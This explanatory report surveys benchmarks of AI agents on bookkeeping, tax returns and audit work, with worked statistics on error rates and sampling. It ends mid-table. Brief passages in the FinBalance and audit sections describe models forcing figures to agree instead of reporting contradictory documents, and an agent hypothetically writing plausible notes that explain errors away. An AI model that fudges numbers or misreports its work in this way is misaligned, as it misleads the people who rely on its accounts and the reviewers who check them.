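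Professional accountants seem able to meet the experts' high standard. As a quality check, accountants who had never seen the tasks solved 20 of them from scratch. Their answers differed from the reference on 3 of 276 criteria, all in the same task. The check was not designed to compare people with models, and 20 tasks is a small sample.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

The last two columns of the table report Pass@8 and Pass^8. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent gets fully right in at least one of *k* attempts, and Pass^k is the share that it gets fully right in all *k*. For a single task, if the agent has a chance *p* of success each time and the attempts are independent,

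Pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The benchmark's scores are averages over all its tasks. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise the right answer, such as code that has to pass a test. A company closing its books usually has one attempt a month and no correct answers to check against, so Pass^k fits its needs better.

The two scores also show that chance explains only part of Claude Fable 5's failures. It succeeded on 9.5% of its attempts. If it had had the same 9.5% chance on every task, it would have solved 55% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, and almost none of them every time. It actually solved 20.1% at least once and 1.9%, or three tasks, every time. It failed about four-fifths of the tasks on every attempt, and succeeded a little under half the time on the rest.

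Running an agent twice can alert a reviewer to errors on tasks the agent gets right half the time, because the two runs will often disagree. On tasks it always fails, both runs may well give the same wrong answer.

The strictest scores are also the least certain. GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.6% represents about four tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 5.2%. In a comparison with human experts, the grader wrongly failed 21 of the 820 criteria that the answers had met, or 2.6%. If those errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with 14 criteria would have about a 30% chance of losing at least one. They probably aren't independent, because a badly worded criterion will cause repeated errors. The grader also wrongly passed 28 criteria. Still, the true Pass^8 could be noticeably higher than 2.6%. The average share of criteria met is much less sensitive to grading errors.

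### Why the best models fail

Benchek and colleagues took 74 low-scoring runs by the top three models and had a language model sort them into failure categories they had developed with accountants. Faulty reasoning accounted for 79% of Claude Fable 5's failures, 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 59% of Muse Spark 1.1's. None of the 74 runs failed because the agent misused a tool. In seven runs, the agent reached a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it, so a reviewer who read only the first half of its work would have found it sound.

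Different models sometimes make the same mistake. When a company took on a new tenant, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the new lease's floor area as the company's total. In a task about moving finished goods out of work in progress, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 used the same source and posted the same kind of wrong cost variance. A firm that has one company's model check another's work will catch some errors, but it can't assume that the two models make mistakes independently.

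On average, agents did only slightly better with a more elaborate harness, the program that gives the model its tools and returns their results. The researchers compared a simple loop with a harness based on Ramp's, which blocks repeated tool calls, checks the inputs to each tool and lets the model delegate to helper agents. The Ramp-based harness raised scores by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and only Grok 4.5 clearly improved, from 40.8% to 48.3%. Claude Fable 5 used helpers in 89% of its runs, about five per task, and scored slightly lower than without them. Kern and colleagues note that the experiment left out the memory, accounting skills and controls in Ramp's product, so it doesn't show how much those would add.

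A larger budget helped some models much more than others. With $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria and scored zero on more than a third of the tasks. With $50, it met 55.2%. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% with $1 and gained less than five points with $50. At the $50 budget, the two models scored within four points of each other, but Claude Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 per run and Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5.25.

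Within a given budget, though, several models scored lower on the tasks where they spent more, probably because hard tasks take more work and still go wrong more often. If an agent spends unusually long on an accrual, a manager should probably look at that accrual more closely.

### A test made of hard cases

The 160 tasks are harder than an ordinary month's work. The developers started with 599 candidates, on which leading models scored consistently high, and kept the companies on whose hardest tasks three of those models did worst. The model that scored 56.4% would therefore do better on a typical day's bookkeeping. The selection may also have slightly disadvantaged Claude, GPT and Gemini models, because the developers used earlier versions of them to choose the tasks, though Claude Fable 5 still came first.

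The developers may also have made the test easier by removing 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for missing information. Staff accountants do this constantly, but the scores don't measure whether an agent knows when to stop and ask what a payment was for.

Scores have risen since July. By late November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* put Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the order of the three means little. The rise from 56.4% isn't an exact measure of progress because the test also changed. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the test now has 100 tasks, averages four runs instead of three, and penalises an agent for hedging across several answers. Mercor still says the best models "fully complete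 only a small share of tasks on the first try".

### From documents to a balance sheet

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes in individual entries from mistakes in adding them up, which the grading in APEX-Accounting doesn't do. A model receives a bundle of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents, some of them irrelevant, along with the opening balances and a list of accounts. It has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, and produce the closing balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 bundles the documents contradict each other, for example because an invoice total doesn't match its parts, and the model should report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

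Tumpati and colleagues tested six models, and the best got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of the cases that had one. They then fed the models' journal entries into ordinary ledger software to produce the balance sheets instead. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were right 6.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% for those the software built from its entries. Three other models showed gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. All four models had written many correct sets of entries and then added them up wrongly. A company can avoid these errors by having its accounting software do all the adding.

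The citations were worse, and the remedy is less obvious. In a smaller set of bundles that the researchers studied more closely, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citing reduced this by only 1.4 points. Such an entry doesn't harm the accounts, but a reviewer who follows the citation will find a document that doesn't support the figure, and may waste time or lose confidence in a correct entry.

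In another experiment, the software told a model where its balance sheet disagreed with its own entries, such as reporting current assets of $48,500 when the entries implied $51,300. The model then had one chance to revise its answer. The share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points across three model families, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at reporting contradictory documents. Plausibly, being told about a difference encourages a model to make the numbers agree, even when it should report that they can't. The models in AccountingBench seem to have responded to similar pressure in the same way.

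Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort. The 46% therefore understates what the best agents of late 2026 could do. The documents were cleaner than real ones because a program generated them from human-written templates.

### Where agents score above 90%

DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* reports much better results, though DualEntry has a commercial interest because it sells accounting software. Its test has 101 short tasks in eight areas. The current version dates from October 2026, and later models have been added since. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the top score of 91.1%, or 92 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon passed 86.1% of the tasks in all three of its runs.

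One DualEntry task reads, "Reconcile: bank $8,200, GL $9,700, deposit in transit $1,500." The agent only has to check that the bank balance plus the deposit equals the ledger balance. In APEX-Accounting, the agent would have to find the two balances in separate files, notice the missing deposit and confirm that it was real. Another DualEntry task asks for January's share of a $12,000 insurance premium that covers 12 months. The task states the period of cover, which the agent in the earlier insurance example missed.

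A model can also pass most tasks without a perfect score, since it needs only 0.8 out of 1 in two of three runs. DualEntry warns that a pass does not prove that every accounting detail is correct. The agents save their entries as drafts and never post them, a sensible precaution in a real company too.

Results vary between areas, but each area has only 12 or 13 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon passed 75% of the bank reconciliations, while Kimi K3.1 Pro passed all of them. In accounts receivable, scores ranged from 33.3% to 91.7% across models.

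Comparisons with DualEntry's earlier rounds are unreliable. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported a top score of 77.3% from a round earlier in 2026, which also had 101 tasks. In DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*, the leading model scored 92% on classifying transactions and on journal entries, but 50% on the month-end close. DualEntry says that results from incompatible versions should not be ranked together, so the rise from 77.3% to 91.1% may partly reflect changes in the test.

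Agents may already match people on short tasks. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* had leading models and outsourced accountants classify the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, then checked them against answers from a panel of professional accountants. Digits is a vendor and included its own product in the test, but this is one of the few direct comparisons with people. Models have also improved at this task. In October 2025, Public Accountant reported an earlier Digits test in which no general-purpose model classified more than 70% of transactions correctly.

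### How 91%, 56% and 2.6% can all be true

| Test | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccountingBench | A real company's records, month after month | Balances close to an accountant's | Within 1% after a month, over 15% out later |
| APEX-Accounting, July 2026 | A short request and a company's files | Each criterion met | 56.4% |
| APEX-Accounting, July 2026 | The same | Every criterion met in all eight runs | 2.6% |
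| FinBalance | Documents and opening balances | A balance sheet correct to the cent | 46% |
| DualEntry, October 2026 | One request that usually contains the facts | A score of 0.8 in two of three runs | 91.1% |

Newer models account for only part of the gap between 56.4% and 91.1%. The same model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the top score on both DualEntry's test (91.1%) and the revised APEX-Accounting (71.5%).

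How a test counts successes can affect an agent's score even more than the choice of model. Suppose an agent gets each fact or judgement right 95% of the time, independently. On a task that needs only one, it scores 95%. On a task that needs 14, it still gets 95% of them right on average, but it gets all 14 right only 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). If it attempts that task eight times, it has a 0.3% chance of getting everything right in all eight attempts and a 99.5% chance of doing so in at least one. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a 99.5% success rate for the same agent that a sceptic could dismiss by truthfully citing 0.3%.

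Taking the majority of three runs also raises the score. An agent with an 80% chance of passing a task passes it in at least two of three runs 90% of the time, but in all three only 51% of the time. The effect on Gemini 4 Argon's score was probably small, because it passed 87 of its 92 successful tasks in every run.

Which score matters to a company depends on how it uses the output. If a bookkeeper checks every draft entry against its invoice, the share of entries that are right is a fair guide to the time saved. If the agent closes the month and the figures go to a bank, the whole close has to be right the first time, so the 9.5% that Claude Fable 5 scored in July on deliberately hard tasks is more relevant than its 56.4%.

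### Five hundred entries at 99%

Small error rates add up over a month's entries. An agent that records 500 entries a month and gets each one right 99% of the time will make five errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month with no errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

| Accuracy per entry | Expected errors in a month | Chance of a clean month | Chance of twelve clean months |
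|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% | 0.2% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% | 55% |

The calculation ignores the size of the errors, so a month that isn't clean may still be free of material misstatement. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue in bookkeeping. An agent that misunderstands a supplier's contract will probably misrecord every invoice from that supplier. Suppose the 500 entries come from five suppliers with 100 invoices each, and the agent has a 1% chance of misunderstanding each supplier. The expected number of errors is still five, but the chance of a clean month rises from 0.7% to 95%. In the other 5% of months, the agent repeats the same mistake on all 100 invoices from at least one supplier. A company might go a year without seeing an error and then find a large one.

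Errors can also cause more errors. An agent that copies past entries will copy the wrong ones too, and AccountingBench's models struggled more once their opening balances were wrong. Because errors in one month make errors in the next more likely, an agent may do worse over a continuous year than its results on twelve separate months would suggest.

Even when errors are independent, they are rarely spread evenly. Rent is the same every month, while an accrual for unbilled legal work takes judgement. An agent that gets 490 routine entries right every time and 10 difficult ones right half the time still averages 99% accuracy, or five errors a month, but its chance of a month with no errors is only 0.1%. A reviewer who knows which ten entries are difficult can find every error by checking those ten, whereas a reviewer who checks ten of the 500 at random has about a one-in-ten chance of finding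 any.

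## Can agents prepare a correct tax return?

A mistake in the ledger can carry over into the tax return. Returns are also hard to prepare correctly because the rules change every year, one figure can affect several forms, and there is no equivalent of a bank statement to check the result against. Nearly all published tests of AI agents on tax preparation use US federal income tax returns for individuals.

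### The steps of a return

Suppose a married couple have a four-year-old child. One spouse earns a salary of $70,000, and the other earns $10,000 as a freelance illustrator. They pay $6,000 for daycare. To prepare their return for 2026, somebody has to:

1. gather the employer's wage statement, the client's statement of freelance fees and the daycare receipts;
2. extract the amounts;
3. classify each amount, for example by deciding that the freelance fees are business income;
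4. apply the rules for 2026;
5. compute the tax;
6. carry each result to the other forms that need it;
7. file the return.

Tax software has done the last four steps for decades. It relies on a tax engine, which applies coded rules to do the calculations for each form. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) note in *TaxCalcBench* that companies have only ever built about a dozen of these engines, because the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), publishes the rules in English and provides no answer key. A language model is more useful in the first three steps, where the documents vary and some of the facts are in emails or handwritten notes. The fourth step needs both an engine and a model, because an engine can store the 2026 rates but can't decide whether the illustrator is running a business or has a hobby.

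### One wrong label

Suppose an agent reads every amount correctly but enters the $10,000 as "other income", a line for income that belongs nowhere else, instead of as self-employment income. The table shows both versions of the return with the federal figures for 2026.

| | Self-employment income | "Other income" |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and freelance fees | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Deduction for half of self-employment tax | $707 | $0 |
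| Standard deduction | $32,200 | $32,200 |
| Deduction for business income | $1,859 | $0 |
| **Taxable income** | **$45,234** | **$47,800** |
| Income tax | $4,931 | $5,243 |
| Child tax credit | −$2,200 | −$2,200 |
| Childcare credit | −$1,050 | $0 |
| Self-employment tax | $1,413 | $0 |
| **Total tax** | **$3,094** | **$3,043** |
| Still to pay if the employer withheld $2,000 | $1,094 | $1,043 |

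Freelancers pay self-employment tax towards Social Security and Medicare, which they calculate on a separate form, Schedule SE. If freelance income is wrongly labelled "other income", the return omits that form. The couple also loses the childcare credit, because both spouses normally need earnings to claim it and "other income" doesn't count. The return is still consistent, since the childcare form correctly shows a credit of zero for a spouse with no earnings, every form adds up, and every figure matches the form it came from.

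The total is only $51 too low, because the missing self-employment tax roughly cancels out the lost credit and the extra income tax. A reviewer who knew roughly what the couple should owe would probably accept it. But the illustrator's Social Security record would be missing a year of earnings. If the couple had two children in daycare, the same mistake would make them overpay by about $1,000.

A tax engine would calculate the right-hand column correctly. Some programs might flag daycare costs when there is no second income, but the engine cannot determine what the client paid the $10,000 for.

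Errors from using the wrong year's rules can be just as hard to see. *TaxBench*, a test by Rivet, an accounting firm that uses AI, includes a question about the childcare credit for a taxpayer with one child, $15,000 of childcare costs and an income of $28,050. Rivet's answer, which is correct for 2025, is $840, or 28% of the $3,000 of costs that count. Many models applied the more familiar rate of 20%, which gives $600. Congress raised the rates starting in 2026, so a model that used the 2025 rule for a 2026 return would calculate $840, when the same family's maximum credit is now 43%, or $1,290.

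### TaxCalcBench in 2025

Bock and colleagues work at Column Tax, which builds a tax engine, so they had tax expertise and a commercial interest in the result. Their July 2025 test covers only calculation, because the model receives all the necessary information already extracted and labelled. The test uses 51 invented taxpayers with fairly simple federal returns for 2024.

Under strict scoring, a return passes only if every line the test checks on the main form is exactly right. Lenient scoring allows an error of up to $5 on each line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns right under strict scoring and 52% under lenient scoring. It got 81% of individual lines right, which suggests that a single mistake often caused errors in the lines that depended on it.

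Much of the gap between the strict and lenient scores came from calculating tax with the tax brackets instead of looking it up in the IRS tax table. The IRS requires taxpayers with taxable income below $100,000 to use the table, which gives everyone within a $50 band the same tax. For a taxable income of exactly $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the brackets and got $2,789, but the table gives $2,792. Bock and colleagues regard the strict score as the only one that matters, because the IRS expects an exact return. The lenient score is more informative for a taxpayer worried about a large bill, because a $3 error does little harm.

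Other errors were more serious. When Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated a health insurance credit for 2024, it swapped two lines of the form and used the wrong poverty level. It used the official 2024 level of $15,060, but the 2024 credit is based on the 2023 level of $14,580.

### The same test in late 2026

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on TaxCalcBench returns for 2025. The table compares their October 2026 results with the original results.

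| Model | Tax year | Every line exact | Every line within $5 | Individual lines exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2024 | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2024 | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| GPT-6 | 2025 | 38% | 54% | 83% |
| GPT-6 with web search | 2025 | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2025 | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2025 | 64% | 76% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2025 | 40% | 50% | 84% |
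| Claude Fable 5.1 with web search | 2025 | 48% | 64% | 84% |

Without web search, the 2026 models barely improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro despite being far stronger at mathematics, so arithmetic was probably not their main problem. Congress changed several deductions in mid-2025, and a model that relies on memory may not know the new amounts or the contents of the tax table. Web search lets it look them up, which would explain why GPT-6 gained 28 percentage points. Even with web search and all the inputs provided, GPT-6 got a third of these returns wrong.

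### Returns from source documents

*TaxLab*, from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, includes more of an accountant's work than *TaxCalcBench*, which leaves out most of it. An agent receives an empty return, a collection of IRS guidance and some of the facts about a taxpayer. It has to get the remaining facts by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked. A certified public accountant reviewed all 55 cases, which are for tax year 2025.

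Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of returns, the highest share of any model tested. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome most often, in 81.8% of returns. But at least one in six of its returns had the right outcome and at least one wrong field, because no model got every checked field right in more than 64.0% of returns. The stronger models' errors were concentrated in a few areas. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was about five times its average, so a firm using it would benefit from checking that deduction every time.

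Older models did much worse when they had to work from realistic paperwork. In April 2026, *Realm*, a test from micro1, a company that sells AI training data, gave three models wage statements, investment statements and other documents and asked for a complete return. They met about 50% of the criteria for copying figures to the right line, 40% for intermediate calculations and 23% for final amounts such as the refund. micro1 concludes that long calculations are the bottleneck. But the models also failed about half of the copying criteria, and a calculation engine can't correct a return if the figures entered, such as wages, are wrong.

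The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports a test of four chatbots on eight fictional tax situations from a tax software company's training materials. Their refund or bill amounts were off by more than $2,000 on average. The most advanced versions did better when the journalists first sorted every fact by tax document, but most taxpayers would want the chatbot to do that sorting.

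### How often people get returns wrong

Human preparers also make many mistakes. In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, sent undercover staff to 19 paid preparers. Of these, 17 calculated the wrong refund and 12 left out income that wasn't on a wage statement, such as cash tips. The office also estimated from IRS audits of returns for 2006 to 2009 that about 60% of returns from paid preparers contained errors, compared with about 50% of those that people prepared themselves.

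These figures are old, 19 visits is a small sample, and people with complicated finances are more likely to pay for help. An error can also be trivial. Nobody seems to have given the same returns to agents and to ordinary paid preparers, so it isn't clear which would do better. An agent with TaxLab's 64% might well do better than some high-street preparers. For the calculation alone, though, it is fairer to compare agents with a tax engine.

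### Should the model do the calculation?

The simplest design gives the model the rules and the taxpayer's facts and has it work out the tax. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) uses this design as its baseline, putting the statutes, the facts and the question into a single prompt. The model calculates each return from scratch, so it can make new mistakes on each one.

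Han and colleagues had the model write a tax engine instead. The model read the forms and their instructions and wrote a small function for each line. Ordinary software ran the program on sample returns, and the model rewrote any function that gave the wrong result. GPT-6's finished program got every return right for 2024 and 2025, and its first draft for 2025 got 95% right. Human developers spent more than two years and $16 million building Direct File, the IRS's own filing system.

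The comparison with GPT-6's 66% is a little loose because the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same returns. The percentages for 2025 are consistent with about 50 returns for direct calculation and 40 for the programs. A program that passes all the test returns may still be wrong, because the returns exercised only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths that the code can take. When Han and colleagues checked 50 functions from Claude Opus 5.5's program more rigorously, six were wrong. Another disagreed with the human-written reference because the reference wrongly gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

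A mistake in such a program affects every return that uses the faulty part. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 got the refund line wrong, so it produced an incorrect return for every taxpayer who was due a refund. But a developer can find the mistake, correct it once and test the correction. When a model calculates each return itself, correcting a mistake in one person's return doesn't prevent mistakes in the next.

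A third design leaves calculation to an existing engine and has the model fill in the inputs. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built for a network of more than 30 accounting firms. The agent sorts a client's documents, extracts data with references to the sources, and enters the figures in the engine. Accountants then correct and approve the return. The system handled 7,000 returns in its first season.

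The developers report accuracy of "up to 97%" and say the agent cut preparation time by about a third. The share of returns with at least 75% of their fields right rose from a quarter at launch to 86% six weeks later, but a return that only just meets this standard still has a quarter of its fields to correct. Srinivasan and colleagues also measured accuracy against the returns that the accountants filed, so if the agent called the illustrator's fees "other income" and the accountant didn't notice, the field would count as correct.

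In *Transitioning Tax Law into Computational Systems*, Yadamsuren tested a similar division of work on one rule, which exempts part of the profit on selling a home. A language model turned the taxpayer's story into structured facts, such as how long they had owned the home and lived there, and fixed rules determined how much was exempt. The system was right in all 77 scenarios, but these came from official guidance, whose examples usually state the relevant facts clearly. Real clients may leave out relevant facts, such as having rented the house out for two years.

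Tax software companies have been cautious about letting models calculate. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, tested leading models before the 2026 season and judged them too unreliable for tax preparation, according to Money (2026). Intuit has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a calculation engine, but Han and colleagues' results support the conclusion. In October 2026, the professional package CCH Axcess added an agent that prepares returns for accountants to review (O'Bannon, 2026, *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation*).

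A firm that already has a tested tax engine has little reason to let a model do the calculation. The engine prevents arithmetic errors, wrong tables and figures lost between forms. The firm can then focus its review on whether each amount has the right label and what the client forgot to mention.

### Tax advice from chatbots

Many people ask a chatbot tax questions without having it prepare anything. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) cites a survey in which 26% of US workers planned to use AI to help with their taxes in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. Some wrong answers do no harm, because tax software or an accountant will correct them when the person files, but others lead people to sell a house or move to another state before anyone prepares a return.

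For the 2026 tax season, the personal finance company NerdWallet had three employees each ask ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity the same seven questions, which produced 63 conversations. Woock reports in *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* that the chatbots got almost everything right on the three questions from an IRS practice exam. They did worse on the four open-ended questions, which required them to find out about the person asking. One answer gave a standard deduction that was wrong by nearly $3,000, and several told people to file in the wrong state. Woock gives no overall error rate, and the test used the chatbots' default versions, which are weaker than the best ones.

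The other consumer tests are narrower. Shibu cites a Loyola University Chicago study in which chatbots were wrong about two-thirds of the time when asked how much of a home sale is exempt, the rule that Yadamsuren later automated. The Finance Buff, a finance blog, asked the free version of ChatGPT for a retired person's 2026 tax, and it answered $325 when the correct amount was about $1,640. Chatbots from the IRS and tax companies have also had trouble. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that incorrect answers from the IRS's chat tools could lead people to file incorrect returns. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, cited a Washington Post review in which two tax companies' chatbots gave inaccurate or irrelevant answers up to half the time.

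Agents that can research the law do better, even on harder questions. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* has 193 questions that a company's tax department might research, mostly about corporate tax. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 77.6%, but only 49.2% of its answers met every requirement. Models scored highest on numbers and calculations and lower on filing requirements and disputes. Claude Fable 5.1's answers averaged 2,366 words, while the experts' reference answers averaged 601, so a tax manager has about four times as much to check.

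As in bookkeeping, different models can make the same mistake. Eleven of 18 models missed the same essential point in a public Vals AI question about tax credits for business partners in New York and California.

One of Rivet's clients was about to sell shares in a small company and asked three chatbots whether New York would honour a federal tax exemption on the profit. All three wrongly said it would not. The client was planning to leave the state and had started getting prices for moving trucks by the time they spoke to Rivet's accountants.

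## Can agents find misstatements and choose what an auditor tests?

Auditors test only some of a company's invoices and journal entries. An agent can choose the items, test them, or do both. It can miss a misstatement by choosing the wrong items or by overlooking an error in an item it tests.

### How many items to test

Suppose that a share *p* of a company's invoices are wrong, and an auditor tests *n* invoices drawn at random. If the auditor recognises a share *d* of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one is

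1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ

When 5% of the invoices are wrong, an auditor who recognises every error has to test 59 invoices to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An agent that recognises 80% of the errors it sees has to test 74. Rarer errors require much larger samples:

| Share of invoices that are wrong | Tester recognises every error | Tester recognises 80% | Tester recognises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
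| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

Testing another 15 invoices takes an agent little extra work. The greater danger is that the auditor doesn't know the agent catches only 80% of wrong invoices, and stops at 59. If the agent finds nothing wrong in those, the auditor will conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the invoices are wrong, when the result only rules out error rates above about 6%.

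The formula also assumes that the agent is equally likely to recognise every error. But it might recognise most types every time and always miss costs recorded in the wrong month. If those errors are the client's main problem, a larger sample will hardly help. Testing more items reduces only what the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, calls sampling risk, the risk that comes from testing only some items. It does not reduce nonsampling risk, which comes from everything else.

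### Random samples and targeted selections

IAASA's *ISA 530* (2022), the Irish text of the international standard, defines audit sampling as testing only some of the items in a population, with every item having a chance of selection. The auditor can then draw conclusions about the untested items. PCAOB's *AS 2315* likewise describes sampling as a way to evaluate a whole account balance or class of transactions.

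Suppose a company has 10,000 purchase invoices totalling $5 million. An auditor draws 100 at random, which total $50,000, and finds that the company overstated them by $600, or 1.2%. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, requires the auditor to project this error to the population, in a standard that conforms with ISA 530. The projected misstatement is 1.2% of $5 million, or $60,000. If materiality is $70,000, the accounts pass, but the margin is small and the sample may by chance contain less error than the population. If an agent did the testing and recognised only 80% of the misstated amount, the best estimate rises to $75,000, which is material.

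The auditor could instead pick the 60 journal entries that look most suspicious, such as those for large round amounts posted late on the last day of the year. If 12 of them are wrong, the auditor can't conclude that 20% of the ledger is wrong or that the rest is clean. Standards allow both targeted selection and sampling, and many auditors combine them by testing the riskiest items and drawing a random sample from the rest.

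If an auditor asks a language model for 59 invoices "at random", it may favour some over others, so ordinary software should draw the sample. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, describes a representative sample as one whose results correspond, at a stated level of risk, to what the auditor would have found by examining every item in the same way. If an agent examines such a sample and misses a fifth of the errors, it would also miss about a fifth of those in the whole population. The sample results would then match what the agent would report for the population but understate the actual errors.

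An agent might also explain an error away. It can easily write a plausible note saying that a wrong invoice was a one-off caused by a new employee, and an auditor who accepts the note will leave the error out of the projection. The AUASB standard allows auditors to exclude an error only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has given them a high degree of certainty that the error isn't representative of the population.

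### Checking every entry

Since agents work quickly, an audit firm could have one read the whole ledger. This would remove sampling risk, but the agent would still miss some errors and raise false alarms. Suppose 50 of a ledger's 10,000 entries are wrong, and the agent flags 80% of the wrong entries and 2% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong entries | Correct entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
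| Not flagged | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| **Total** | **50** | **9,950** | **10,000** |

Only one flag in six marks a real error, because correct entries far outnumber wrong ones. At 15 minutes per flag, the auditor would spend about 60 hours on follow-up, 50 of them on correct entries. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.4% for half the flags to mark real errors.

The agent's list of 239 entries still contains 40 errors, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. A flag raises the probability that an entry is wrong from 0.5% to 17%, which is a good reason to check the invoice but not enough to call the entry a misstatement. If an entry isn't flagged, the probability falls to 0.1%.

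Although any one unflagged entry is unlikely to be wrong, the ten errors that the agent missed could all be of a type it doesn't recognise, and together they could be material. The auditor would have to test about 2,500 of the 9,761 unflagged entries at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking the whole ledger also doesn't find omitted costs, because there is no entry for the agent to flag.

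In a real audit, nobody knows the 80% or the 2%. The auditor sees 239 flags, and a ledger with no errors would have produced about 200. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, similarly warns in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that tools covering a whole population may give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional tests do. It adds that comparing the two kinds of evidence numerically may be impossible.

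### Which errors reach the top of the list

*Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) explains that international standards require auditors to test journal entries because even effective internal controls can't prevent every material misstatement. Firms usually test entries with fixed filters, which find only the patterns auditors already know and can raise many false alarms. *AuditCopilot* (2025) tried language models instead, on a real anonymised ledger and a synthetic one.

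Auditors rarely follow up every flag, and international guidance accepts that they will look at only some. The value of flagging therefore depends on what they find before they run out of time. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five types of anomaly in the ledgers of four real audit clients and ran nine statistical detectors on them. The detectors are not language models, but the same limit on auditors' time applies to an agent that ranks entries by suspicion.

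On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three of the detectors scored almost perfectly on the usual measure, with an average of 98 planted anomalies in the first 100 postings they listed. But at least 95.8 of those 98 were of a single type, postings to an account the company had never used before. An auditor who tested those 100 postings would have covered one risk thoroughly and hardly touched the others, such as extreme amounts. Another detector found only a third as many anomalies, but they covered several types, so an auditor might well prefer it.

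Learning from the auditor's feedback didn't solve this. On a synthetic ledger with eight types of anomaly, Gronewald and colleagues retrained a detector on the results of each round of review. The number of real anomalies per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. The detector had learned to find more anomalies of the types the reviewer had already seen. A firm that measures its agent by the share of flags that are genuine may likewise reward it for finding only a few types.

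### From AuditBench to audit workpapers

*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of language models as auditors. Wang and colleagues took 371 financial statements from large listed companies, had a model invent matching transactions, and inserted errors such as a missing row or a wrong number. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly judged whether each statement was right or wrong in every case. When a statement contained one error, GPT-4 found the affected entry 73.7% of the time but completed the whole audit only 4.1% of the time, compared with 2.5% for GPT-3.5. Completing the audit meant naming the error, explaining it, citing the accounting rule and correcting the statement. The 4.1% is partly due to the scoring, which required the wording of the answer to closely match a reference. The work was presented at a 2025 workshop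 as *AuditBench*, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

*FinancialAuditBench* is a much better guide to current agents. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the audit company Modus Audit, used statistics from real audit files to generate six fictional clients, with an average of 179 documents each. The agent has to complete a workpaper, the spreadsheet in which auditors record what they tested, what evidence they found and what they concluded. Each of 11 models attempted all 45 workpapers eight times.

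Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting 95.8% of the criteria on average and getting the whole workpaper right on 69.2% of its attempts. It got 20 of the 45 workpapers right every time and six wrong every time. More computing time can help a good deal. GPT-6 Astra went from 43.6% at medium effort to 71.1% at maximum effort, while its cost per workpaper rose from $2.96 to $8.27. Most of the other models ran only at medium effort.

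The average across all 11 models varied widely with the type of work:

| Workpaper | Fully right | Estimated time for a human auditor |
|---|---|---|
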